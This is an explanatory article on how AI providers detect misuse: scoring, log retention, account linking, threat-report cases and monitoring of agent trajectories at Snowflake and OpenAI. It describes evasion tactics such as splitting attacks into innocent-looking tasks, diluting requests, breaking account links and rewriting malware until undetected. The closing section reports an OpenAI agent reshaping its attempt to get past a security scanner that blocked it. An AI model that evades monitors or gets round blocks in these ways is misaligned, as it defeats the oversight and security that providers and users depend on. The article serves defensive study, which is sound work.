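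*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) uses the same kind of sum for the opposite purpose, to certify that a system's failure rate is low, and shows that the error bound doesn't strictly require independence. In misuse detection, the bound requires that an ordinary user's chance of being flagged never exceeds 1%, whatever they asked before. The novelist breaks that condition after the first flag. A provider could reduce the problem by counting at most one flag per conversation, but it would then collect evidence against misusers more slowly.

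The flag rates matter just as much. In the example, a user's total stays level on average if the detector flags about 4% of their requests. Someone above that rate will eventually cross the threshold, even if they have done nothing wrong. A security researcher with a rate of 5% would cross after about 560 requests, which could be a few months of work. A misuser who stays below 4% will probably never cross. The false alarm rate of one in a million therefore applies only to users whose flag rate is close to the average for ordinary users, and many of the others are professionals with good reasons for their questions.

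Misusers can lower their rate by mixing in ordinary requests. With the rates above, two ordinary requests for each harmful one are enough to stop the total from rising. Brown and colleagues tested this kind of dilution in 2025. In their simplest defence, a classifier read each user's last *k* requests, with *k* below 100. It worked when about half of a misuser's requests were harmful, but failed when there were many ordinary requests, because these pushed the earlier evidence out of the last *k*.

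Their second defence selected up to 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores from each user's history of 10 to 400 requests, and gave only those to the classifier. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the classifier, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the classifier needs some ability to reason about how the requests fit together. Heavy dilution still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every classifier they tried. The simulated users' histories were drawn at random from a pool of questions. Real histories have more structure, which could make detection easier or harder.

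Past good behaviour can also hide misuse. An ordinary user's total falls by 0.071 per request, so after 200 ordinary requests it is about −14. If the user then turns to misuse, or someone steals the account, the total takes about 194 further requests to reach the threshold instead of 96. *SafeDream* (2026), which proposes a way to catch jailbreaks early, uses a version of the sum called CUSUM that never falls below zero, so a long run of ordinary requests doesn't delay the detection of later misuse.

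However, CUSUM loses the lifetime guarantee. Every ordinary user will eventually cross the threshold, and the provider is guaranteed only that false alarms will be at least a million requests apart on average. For a service with a million ordinary users who each make ten requests a day, that allows up to about ten false alarms a day. Human reviewers can still handle that many, and CUSUM is probably better than a method whose lifetime guarantee an old account can exploit.

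A provider also has to keep monitoring an account after it looks safe. Singh studied attackers who behave normally until an evaluator certifies the system, then attack. Monitoring that continued after certification and could withdraw permission cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, even though the attacker could see the monitor's rule and its current value. Some of that reduction came from stopping the agent, so it also completed fewer legitimate tasks. The monitor didn't require the exact attack rate, because it averaged the evidence over a range of possible rates.

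If the misuser divides the 96 requests among four accounts, each account's total reaches only about 3.5. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this type from AI agents that each saw only one piece of a cybersecurity exercise. At modest false-positive rates, a monitor that read one agent's context at a time caught it only a fifth as often as earlier attacks. Their defence groups similar requests from different accounts, adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group, and has a language model read the group if the sum is high enough.

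With 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing 1.47% of innocent conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same error rate. Each test stream contained about 27,200 innocent conversations, so even the better monitor refused about 400 of them to stop an attack of 272 conversations. The improvement was larger with ten innocent conversations per harmful one, but real traffic probably has far more innocent conversations per harmful one than either test.

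### Reading the whole sequence

A language model that reads the requests together can detect connections between them that a sum of separate scores can't capture. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight monitors that do this by reassessing the user's overall aim as each request arrives. They also published a set of harmful agent tasks divided into harmless-looking steps. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) turned 582 of these tasks and 583 benign counterparts into full agent transcripts, using a language model to write the agent's part and the results of its tools. The tasks had three to thirteen steps.

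Each monitor could flag up to 10% of innocent transcripts. A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of harmful transcripts, and one given everything up to that point caught 95.6%. The first figure is surprisingly good, given how badly classifiers did on single questions in 2025. One likely reason is that these agents often did something openly harmful, such as writing a phishing email, well before the final step. Someone who misuses a model only by asking it questions leaves no such evidence in the log.

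The 10% allowance is also generous, since it would permit 100,000 false flags among a million innocent sessions.

History helped much less with timing. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if a monitor's first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. The monitor with the full history did this in 16.6% of harmful transcripts, and the best monitor did it in 49.5%. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps. This matters a great deal for a system that blocks users automatically, but less for an auditor who reads the log afterwards, because an early flag still leads to the right session.

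The choice of what to judge mattered more than the amount of history. The monitor with the full history, which rated the intent behind the tasks as a whole, had an AUC of 0.960 on divided tasks but 0.521 on prompt injection. Another monitor read the same history but rated only the agent's latest action, and its AUC was 0.952 on divided tasks and 0.985 on prompt injection. A provider that builds its monitoring around users' intentions could therefore miss attacks on the user, such as prompt injection, even with a complete log.

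Giving a model more text can make it worse at detecting attacks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a record of a few dozen sessions, which it saw either one session at a time, as the full log in order, or as 50 fragments that a separate program picked as the most telling. The test had 26 attacks. In a second version, another model rewrote the suspicious sessions to get them past the judge that reads one session at a time. The last column covers innocent scenarios designed to look like attacks.

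| What the model reads | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Rewritten attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 selected fragments | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The model missed some attacks even though the full log always fitted into its context window. It found five of the 12 rewritten attacks that had become undetectable in single sessions. But it missed six that the session-by-session judge still caught, apparently because the one odd session looked minor among twenty or more that seemed authorised.

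The numbers are small, Azarafrooz works for a company in this field, and all the models came from one family. The session-by-session judge was also bound to do worse because the rewriting targeted it directly. Still, the advantage of a small selection agrees with the 2025 result for 30 requests per user. Both results suggest that a provider needs access to a long history but doesn't have to keep all of it.

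### How a retention window limits detection

Suppose the misuser spreads the 96 requests evenly over 60 days, and the provider calculates the running total only from records it still has. When the provider deletes old records, the requests in them no longer count toward the total.

| Records kept for | Misuser's requests on record | Typical total | How much more probable the record is under misuse |
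|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 96 | 13.9 | About 1,000,000 times |
| 30 days | 48 | 6.9 | About 1,000 times |
| 7 days | 11 | 1.6 | About 5 times |

Halving the retention window halves the total, which is a logarithm, so the strength of the evidence falls from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand. With 30 days of records, the typical misuser never gets near the threshold, though about one in ten would have enough flags by chance to cross it in any given stretch of 48 requests.

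The provider could lower the threshold to 6.9, but that would raise the limit on the false alarm rate to one in 1,000. Among a million ordinary users, up to 1,000 could then come under suspicion instead of one. The real number could be even higher, because the provider restarts the count as old records drop out, which gives each user new chances to cross the threshold by accident.

How much a limited retention window hurts detection depends on how quickly the misuser makes requests. A misuser has to make about 3.2 requests a day to reach 13.8 within 30 days, and nearly 14 a day to reach it within seven. An agent working through a task could easily make 96 requests in an afternoon, so a short window would be enough to catch it. Longer retention mainly helps against people who are patient or don't use AI much. Axios reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of retention on its most capable models,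 citing attacks that span several requests. The calculation supports that reasoning for fast attacks but gives no particular reason to stop at 30 days.

A better detector can shorten the time logs need to be kept. If it flagged 20% of the misuser's requests instead of 10%, and still flagged 1% of ordinary users' requests, the misuser's score would rise by 0.43 per request and cross the threshold after about 32 requests. At the same pace, that would take 20 days instead of 60. The retention period that detection requires therefore changes with the detector, so it is hard to defend any single period as the required one.

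### Stored scores and stored text

A provider can score each request when it arrives, add the score to the account's total, and delete the text immediately. It then has to store only one number per account. The total can keep growing for 60 days or for years, and the misuser still crosses the threshold after about 96 requests. If detection meant only raising an alarm, the provider would hardly need to keep any text.

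After an alarm, the provider can't tell from a total of 13.8 whether the user is the misuser or the novelist with six flags in a row. Without the text of the requests, nobody can check whether the detector was right, and the novelist can't point to the manuscript to explain the flags. If the provider kept text for 30 days, an investigator would find about half of the misuser's requests, including perhaps five of the ten or so that drew flags. That may be enough to recognise the project, but not to establish when it began.

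A dated score for each request can show more than a total. Pramod and colleagues stored every score their monitors gave, so anyone can apply a different threshold later without rerunning the models. A provider that did the same could correct its flag rates after learning that security researchers are flagged 5% of the time, and remove those researchers from its list of suspects. With only a total, it would have to restart its count. Dated scores would also let it see whether the suspicious requests came in one evening or over two months.

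Neither form of score helps detect an attack that the detector missed at the time, because harmless-looking requests get low scores and a better detector can't rescore them without their text. The text is also needed for cases like Houze's example, where the evidence lies in how two questions relate.

Keeping a small selection of text, as the 2025 study by Brown and colleagues did with 30 requests per user, is a reasonable compromise for monitoring known dangers. It is less useful for unknown ones, because the detector used to select requests misses the same things as the detector used to flag violations. It also creates a privacy problem, because the provider would delete an ordinary user's dull requests and keep the 30 that a safety classifier rates most suspicious. Those are likely to include questions about drugs, illness, violence or sex, which most people would least like a stranger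 to read.

OpenAI's preview divides the records differently. According to The Next Web, the text would stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys the customer holds. Automated review would send OpenAI only a narrow signal that identifies the type of activity, and the customer would investigate using the full text. This could work well when a company's employee or agent misbehaves without the company's knowledge. If the customer is responsible for the misuse, OpenAI would have to decide based on the signal alone, because only the customer could check it against the text and would have a strong reason not to help.

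## Linking accounts to find coordinated campaigns

A provider can catch someone who spreads misuse over several accounts only by working out which accounts belong together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish reports on campaigns they have stopped. Two of Anthropic's cases show how linking accounts works on real traffic. In one, hackers broke an espionage operation into tasks that looked like ordinary security work. In the other, rival AI companies used thousands of accounts to copy Claude's answers.

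### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The investigation took ten days, and staff banned accounts as they found them.

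The hackers had built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software kept track of the attack and combined results from different sessions, so someone at Anthropic reading a single session might have seen only a routine security test.

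Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but it doesn't say which system flagged it or how long the group had been active by then. The usage records show that, at its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. It also gave Claude a lot of data and got back little text, which suggested that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than explaining anything to a person.

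Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a human operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

A provider could see these patterns in metadata alone. But a company that runs coding agents on a large program also sends rapid requests with far more input than output. An investigator would need the text, or at least the tool calls, to distinguish that company from a coordinated campaign.

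Over longer periods, the activity in the same records looked much more human. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that the group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, also cited the choice of targets and overlaps with earlier Chinese operations. Working hours are only circumstantial evidence, but they are easy to record. Establishing them takes several weeks of timestamps, because one quiet weekend could be chance.

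### What outsiders could check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and domain names, which other organisations could look for in their own logs. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Without them, she wrote, nobody could tell which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often people had to step in.

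Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others it has information-sharing agreements with, but didn't want to make the indicators public. Those partners could search their own systems for them, which answers part of Beaumont's complaint. But sharing them doesn't help anyone check the 80 to 90% figure, which comes from usage logs that only Anthropic holds.

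That figure also leaves out a lot of human effort. Klein said that building the attack software was the hardest part and that people did it. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Anthropic has since published more in its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which lists indicators for several operations. For a network of fake dating apps, for example, it gives domain names, a network address and the apps' names. Outsiders can use these to confirm that the infrastructure existed, but they still have to trust Anthropic about what happened inside the accounts.

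### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI firms of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each over the full campaigns.

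Each prompt revealed little on its own. In one, a user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, as any business customer might. But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Anthropic used several kinds of evidence to link the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and were active at coordinated times, as if someone were spreading one workload across them. Anthropic linked other accounts through network addresses and request metadata. Some metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it. In some cases, other companies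 had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The campaigns continued after February. Dividing the figures in Anthropic's September report by accounts and days shows how little some of the accounts did:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
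| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

The true rates may be higher, since some accounts were probably active only part of the time. Even so, no sensible limit on requests per account would stop someone who sends six a day.

Anthropic has an interest in these findings because the accused companies are its competitors and it used the February cases to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The scale and the repeated prompts are good evidence of organised copying. But the February announcement included no addresses or account records that an outsider could check, so readers have to rely largely on Anthropic's word about which companies were responsible.

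### Scoring what two accounts share

Anthropic names its signals but doesn't explain how it combines them. A common method treats each account as a node in a network and gives every pair of accounts a score based on what they share. Details that strangers rarely have in common add more to the score, so a shared payment card counts for more than a browser that millions of people use.

If *q* is the chance that two unrelated accounts match on a feature, a match adds ln(1/*q*) to the pair's score. The chances below are invented for illustration.

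| Shared feature | Chance for two unrelated accounts | Added to score |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 1 in 3 | 1.1 |
| Pausing and restarting at the same minute | 1 in 100 | 4.6 |
| Unusual prompt template | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 |
| Small rented server | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 |
| Payment card | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

The threshold has to be high because a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. If the features are independent, about 50,000 unrelated pairs will share both a template and their timing. To expect fewer than one accidental match on a given combination of features, the provider needs a score above ln(500,000,000,000) ≈ 26.9.

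Suppose the provider reviews any account that sends more than 1,000 requests a day or whose running total of evidence from suspicious requests reaches 13.8. The five accounts below stay under both limits, but they all use the same unusual template, and they pause and restart together.

| Account | Requests a day | Suspicion total | Card | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 820 | 3.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 790 | 2.8 | 1 | 2 |
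| C | 850 | 3.4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 760 | 2.6 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 810 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |

Template and timing give every pair a score of 16.1, which is too low to link them. A and B also share a card, as do C and D, which raises each pair's score to 29.9. B and C share a server, as do D and E, which raises each pair's score to 27.6. These four links form a chain from A to E, so all five accounts belong to one connected group, even though A and E share neither a card nor a server. The group sends 4,030 requests a day and has a suspicion total of 14.9, so it exceeds both limits.

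Someone still has to examine the group, because five colleagues at a small firm might also share a card, a server and a template, and together they would easily pass 1,000 requests a day. The suspicion total is more useful here than the request count, because ordinary users' totals tend to fall over time.

The chain is also easy to break. If the operator had bought a separate card for D, the group would have split into A, B and C, with a total of 9.3, and D and E, with 5.6, and neither would have reached 13.8. Operators of real campaigns take this precaution. According to Anthropic, one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used had virtual payment cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections.

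Most of the features in the example are metadata, which a provider can keep long after it deletes the text. Keeping them is especially useful for banned accounts, because banned users often come back. Anthropic linked one account, opened under a randomly generated email address, to a banned group of accounts that had used the same proxies. It couldn't have done so without keeping the group's proxy addresses.

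OpenAI's cases include links of both kinds. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A provider can find such a match without reading any conversations. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes another case, in which a batch of comments from one ChatGPT account matched posts by six accounts on X. OpenAI could make that match only if it still had the comments.

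### How shared networks and resellers create false links

The scoring method assumes that the coincidences are independent, which is far from true for accounts that share a reseller. Suppose account A and account F, which belongs to an unrelated translator, both get access through the same reseller. The reseller pays for both accounts with one card, sends their traffic through one server and adds its own instructions to every prompt. A and F then score 13.8 + 11.5 + 11.5 = 36.8, more than any pair in the real group, because the method counts three rare coincidences when the reseller caused all three matches.

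A provider can correct for this by checking how many accounts share each feature. If 20,000 of its million accounts use the same server, the chance of a match is about 1 in 50, and the match adds only 3.9. But this correction also weakens the links between accounts that do work together, so a campaign can hide more easily behind a big reseller. In the February case, Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder.

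A single false link can also join two campaigns. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing the whole pool to Alibaba would have wrongly included its competitors' traffic. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 to Alibaba but doesn't explain how it separated them from the other companies' requests.

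A single account can also mix the activity of unrelated people. The account with the random email address drew attention because of a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Anthropic found that the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had produced the application in about an hour. A reviewer who assumed that the account had only one user would have wrongly connected the other customers to the virus research.

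Stolen API keys, the codes that programs use to reach a model, cause a similar problem. A hacker who targeted European political parties in 2026 collected exposed keys and rotated among them, so that his requests blended in with the real owners' requests. If he used several keys from one server, a linking program would probably connect the owners' accounts and flag the victims as a coordinated campaign. The provider can avoid this only by separating different users' traffic within each account before it compares accounts.

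The records can also include data about people who never opened an account. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. The requests included passwords, company documents and surveillance footage of someone a Moonshot user was tracking. In a separate campaign, Xiaomi fed Claude stored conversations containing names and contact details from hundreds of its users. These people couldn't have known that Anthropic held their data or that its investigators might examine it.

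Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can remove the whole operation at once. One research platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions was back within days of a ban, which supports this approach. But linking accounts wrongly does more harm when the whole group can be cut off. Anthropic's systems can require suspicious users to verify their identity first. This is less drastic than an immediate ban, but it means collecting more personal information from people who may be innocent.

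### New methods in the threat reports

The 2026 reports describe several methods that investigators had rarely or never seen. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had agents monitor whether security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until the product no longer detected it. A criminal group planted instructions in an AI vendor's testing system, which then revealed its API keys. The group tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

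Some attackers also test their methods on the model, which leaves a record. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A provider that notices such tests early could learn about a new attack before anyone uses it at scale. Failed requests are therefore worth keeping, even though the safeguards appear to have worked.

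Google has seen comparable activity on its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that the hacking group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. It also describes automated systems that register accounts and cycle through them, often to abuse free trials.

PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen while it runs, and Gemini returns the place to tap. The prompt is built into the program, so requests from different infected phones should look alike, and Google can use that similarity to link them. The operators can replace the program's API key remotely, so blocking one key may not stop the program for long.

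An AI provider's usage logs don't contain every new attack method. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found criminals with a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular system-administration tool. It concluded that an AI model had helped to write the exploit, because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. It also concluded that the model was probably not Gemini, in which case even a complete log at Google would not have recorded the work.

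OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. But people can reveal their methods by accident. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), members of an influence operation asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which described how they kept their accounts from being exposed. Metadata would have shown only that they were editing text.

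### Why counting techniques can miss the most dangerous accounts

Security teams often judge attackers by how many techniques they use. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tested this measure on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the actor seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

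The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. GTG-1002 scored 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The median account used 16.

Most of the 832 accounts used the model to prepare for attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network they had already entered. Lateral movement predicted high risk better than any other technique, and the accounts that used the model for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

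Guru and colleagues argue that GTG-1002 stood out because it had Claude carry out a series of steps and decide what to do next. The catalogue has no entry for this behaviour. All 13,873 actions fitted existing categories, so a detector that recognised every listed technique could still have missed what was new about the campaign.

The evidence for live execution is stronger than the evidence for orchestration. The finding on lateral movement comes from comparing hundreds of accounts, while the argument about orchestration relies mainly on one group, GTG-1002. That group's score also reflects its break-ins at government agencies, so it doesn't isolate the risk that orchestration added. The study also includes only banned accounts, so it doesn't measure how many legitimate security testers run similar agents. Because violations are so rare, orchestration's usefulness as an alarm depends largely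 on that number.

Still, the finding is a reason for providers to keep more than a technique label for each request. With only labels, a provider can count techniques but can't reconstruct how an agent moved from one step to the next. It also needs the order and time of the tool calls, some record of their results and a way to connect sessions. Anthropic says it is developing signals for multistep autonomous execution, but it hasn't published how often they flag legitimate users.

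## Reviewing agents' action records at Snowflake and OpenAI

Snowflake, which sells a cloud platform for storing and analysing company data, reported in 2026 on 610 sessions of its employees' AI agents that a detector had flagged. Reviewers concluded that nearly all were false alarms, because the work was authorised. OpenAI also monitors the agents it trains and uses, and has described its methods and some results in a series of posts since July 2026.

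In both companies' records, a violation can start with a person who directs an agent to do something forbidden, or with an agent that goes beyond a legitimate task. Snowflake says in one post that its detector targets cyber misuse by users and is not a general detector of misbehaving agents. In another post, Snowflake says the detector covers both cyber misuse and misbehaving agents, along with biological threats and breaches of company policy.

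### How the detector reads a trajectory

Snowflake's software first converts event records from different agents and tools into one format. It then cuts long sessions into chunks, always between two events, and overlaps neighbouring chunks so that related actions are less likely to be separated.

Suppose each chunk holds 100 events and repeats the last 20 of the chunk before it, so the second chunk covers events 81 to 180. If an agent exports a customer list at event 95 and mails it out at event 105, the second chunk contains both actions. If the export happens at event 75 instead, no chunk contains both. Snowflake combines the findings from all chunks into one result per session, but that helps only if at least one chunk looked suspicious by itself.

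Before a model reads anything, the software replaces identities with aliases that last for one session and removes secrets such as access keys. It then scans for sensitive data that it missed. If it finds any, it withholds the whole session from the model and records a failure. Authorised staff can still look up who was involved.

Aliases preserve more evidence than deletion would. In the example of the shop's support agent, a model reading aliases could still detect that the customer file went to someone other than Dana. But the aliases change between sessions, so the model couldn't match the outside address to the same address in a colleague's session. A search for coordinated activity would have to use the original records.

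The reading has two stages. In triage, a lightweight model screens every trajectory and passes on those that might be dangerous. In adjudication, a stronger model examines these with added context, such as the employee's role and what they are authorised to do. Both models must give a decision, the supporting evidence, a short reason and a confidence score.

For the support agent, triage might pick out the export followed by an email to an outside address, and the adjudicator would need the employee's original request to recognise the breach. A security tester's request may sound alarming, and only the authorisation shows that the work is legitimate.

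Snowflake records dropped inputs and unreadable model output as failures, so a session that breaks the detector doesn't count as harmless. Reviewers then confirm the detection, mark the activity as authorised or ask for more context. They must give a reason, which later entries can't overwrite.

### Why most flagged sessions were authorised

Of the 610 flagged sessions, reviewers confirmed 21 as violations and listed 2 more as candidates. Another 26 needed more context, and 561 were authorised engineering and security work. Precision was therefore 3.4%, and it would be only 8.0% even if all 28 open cases proved to be violations.

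The false flags came largely from defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of system data and code optimisation. Many of these tasks involve the same actions as an attack. A security engineer checking whether an intruder could reach a database has to try to reach it, and an engineer investigating a failed login may have to look at how the system handles passwords. The agent's tool calls could be identical in an authorised test and a break-in. The difference is who asked for the work and whether that person had permission, which may be recorded in a ticket or a contract that the agent never saw. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for this context.

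These errors mainly affect employees whose jobs involve security. Reviewers had to examine 561 sessions of colleagues who had done nothing wrong. Snowflake tells its reviewers to treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent, which is sensible because more than nine in ten flags are false.

All these figures come from Snowflake's tests of its own product, which it plans to sell, on its own staff. Snowflake says they don't represent accuracy in production. The detector chose the sessions, so the count doesn't show how many violations it missed. Snowflake also mentions an accuracy of 98.2% in connection with faster models, but accuracy means little when violations are rare. At a base rate of 0.01%, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

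### The arithmetic of a second stage

In the earlier example of a million sessions with 100 violations, a detector produced 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones. Suppose a more careful detector reads only these 10,089 sessions, and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones:

true flags: 0.90 × 90 = 81

false flags: 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100

precision: 81 / (81 + 100) ≈ 45%

At five minutes per flag, human reviewers need about 15 hours instead of 840. But the two stages together miss 19 of the 100 violations, while the first stage alone misses 10.

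This result assumes that the two stages err independently, meaning that the second stage is no more likely to flag an innocent session if the first stage flagged it. Snowflake's false flags suggest that this is often untrue, because an authorised break-in test looks dangerous to any model that has no information about the authorisation.

Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 false flags come from such work, and the second stage wrongly keeps 500 of them, along with about 90 of the other 8,999. Precision then falls from 45% to 81 / 671, or 12%. Shared judgement can also help, since a violation that is obvious to one model is probably obvious to the other. That can save at most the nine true flags that the second stage would have dropped, but shared judgement can also leave thousands of extra false flags.

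Using a different model for the second stage may not solve this if both models read the same text. Different evidence is more likely to help, and one of Snowflake's trials supports this. Over three weeks, the detector examined about 6,000 sessions of employees whose job was to test systems by attacking them. It initially found potentially risky activity by every one of them, but issued no alerts once it took their authorised scope into account. Snowflake doesn't mention any real violations in this group, so the trial can't show whether the detector would catch a tester who used their authorisation to hide one.

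In another trial, the detector read about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff and flagged three people. One flag was correct, since an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled network enumeration (listing the machines and services on a network).

Snowflake looked for missed violations by having three reasoning models read every trace, including those the detector had passed, and sending disagreements to human reviewers. This is a better check than reviewing only flagged traces. But it also depends on the models missing different violations, because a violation that all three overlook never reaches a person. Snowflake doesn't say how many missed violations the check found.

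### Using rules to decide when a model reads

The first stage can also be a set of simple rules, as in the cheaper monitor that Zhang and colleagues built. When a planned action matches a rule, a language model reads the action, the task and the agent's recent records, and can stop the action. The table shows the results on 149 replayed runs, 81 of them unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
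|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Minimal starting rule, generic prompt | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Revised rules and prompt | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised version used 69% fewer tokens than auditing everything, but caught 59 unsafe runs instead of 66. It missed ten that full auditing caught, so it must have caught three that full auditing missed. In five of the ten misses, the rules never sent the decisive action to the model, which better rules would fix. In the other five, the model read the relevant actions but underrated their severity.

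A language model revised the rules over five rounds, and the researchers accepted a revision only if it raised this score:

*J* = detection rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (audit cost / starting cost)

In the formula, halving the starting cost is worth as much as catching another 5% of unsafe runs. A percentage point of detection also counts the same as a percentage point of false positives, which is reasonable when half the runs are unsafe. In the million-session example, though, a point of detection is one violation, while a point of false positives is about 10,000 innocent sessions. A company tuning its rules this way would want to give false positives far more weight.

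The detection rates also depend on Zhang and colleagues' unusual decision to count refusals as detections. The auditing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sometimes refused to read a trace because of harmful content in it. Of the 59 detections by the revised version, 14 were based only on refusals. Without them, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the model refused because a task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and it stopped refusing when the researchers deleted that word.

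Counting refusals as flags worked in this test, where refusals occurred in 14 unsafe runs and only one safe run. It would probably work less well at a company like Snowflake, where harmless security work can produce logs full of attack code.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two simulated multi-agent systems, with ten attacks and ten benign runs in each. Rules plus audits caught every attack, raised no false alarms and used 82% and 86% fewer tokens than full auditing in the two systems. Most of the reduction came from benign runs, which almost never triggered a rule. The researchers suggest that later tests include benign runs with legitimate sensitive operations, the kind of work that caused most of Snowflake's false flags. Without such tests, it is hard to tell whether the reduction would hold for that work.

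### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and gave to a limited number of staff. When it ran into a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way around, whereas earlier models usually stopped. In one case, after a security scanner blocked it, the model changed the form of its next attempt so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. A check that looked at each action separately could have passed every step.

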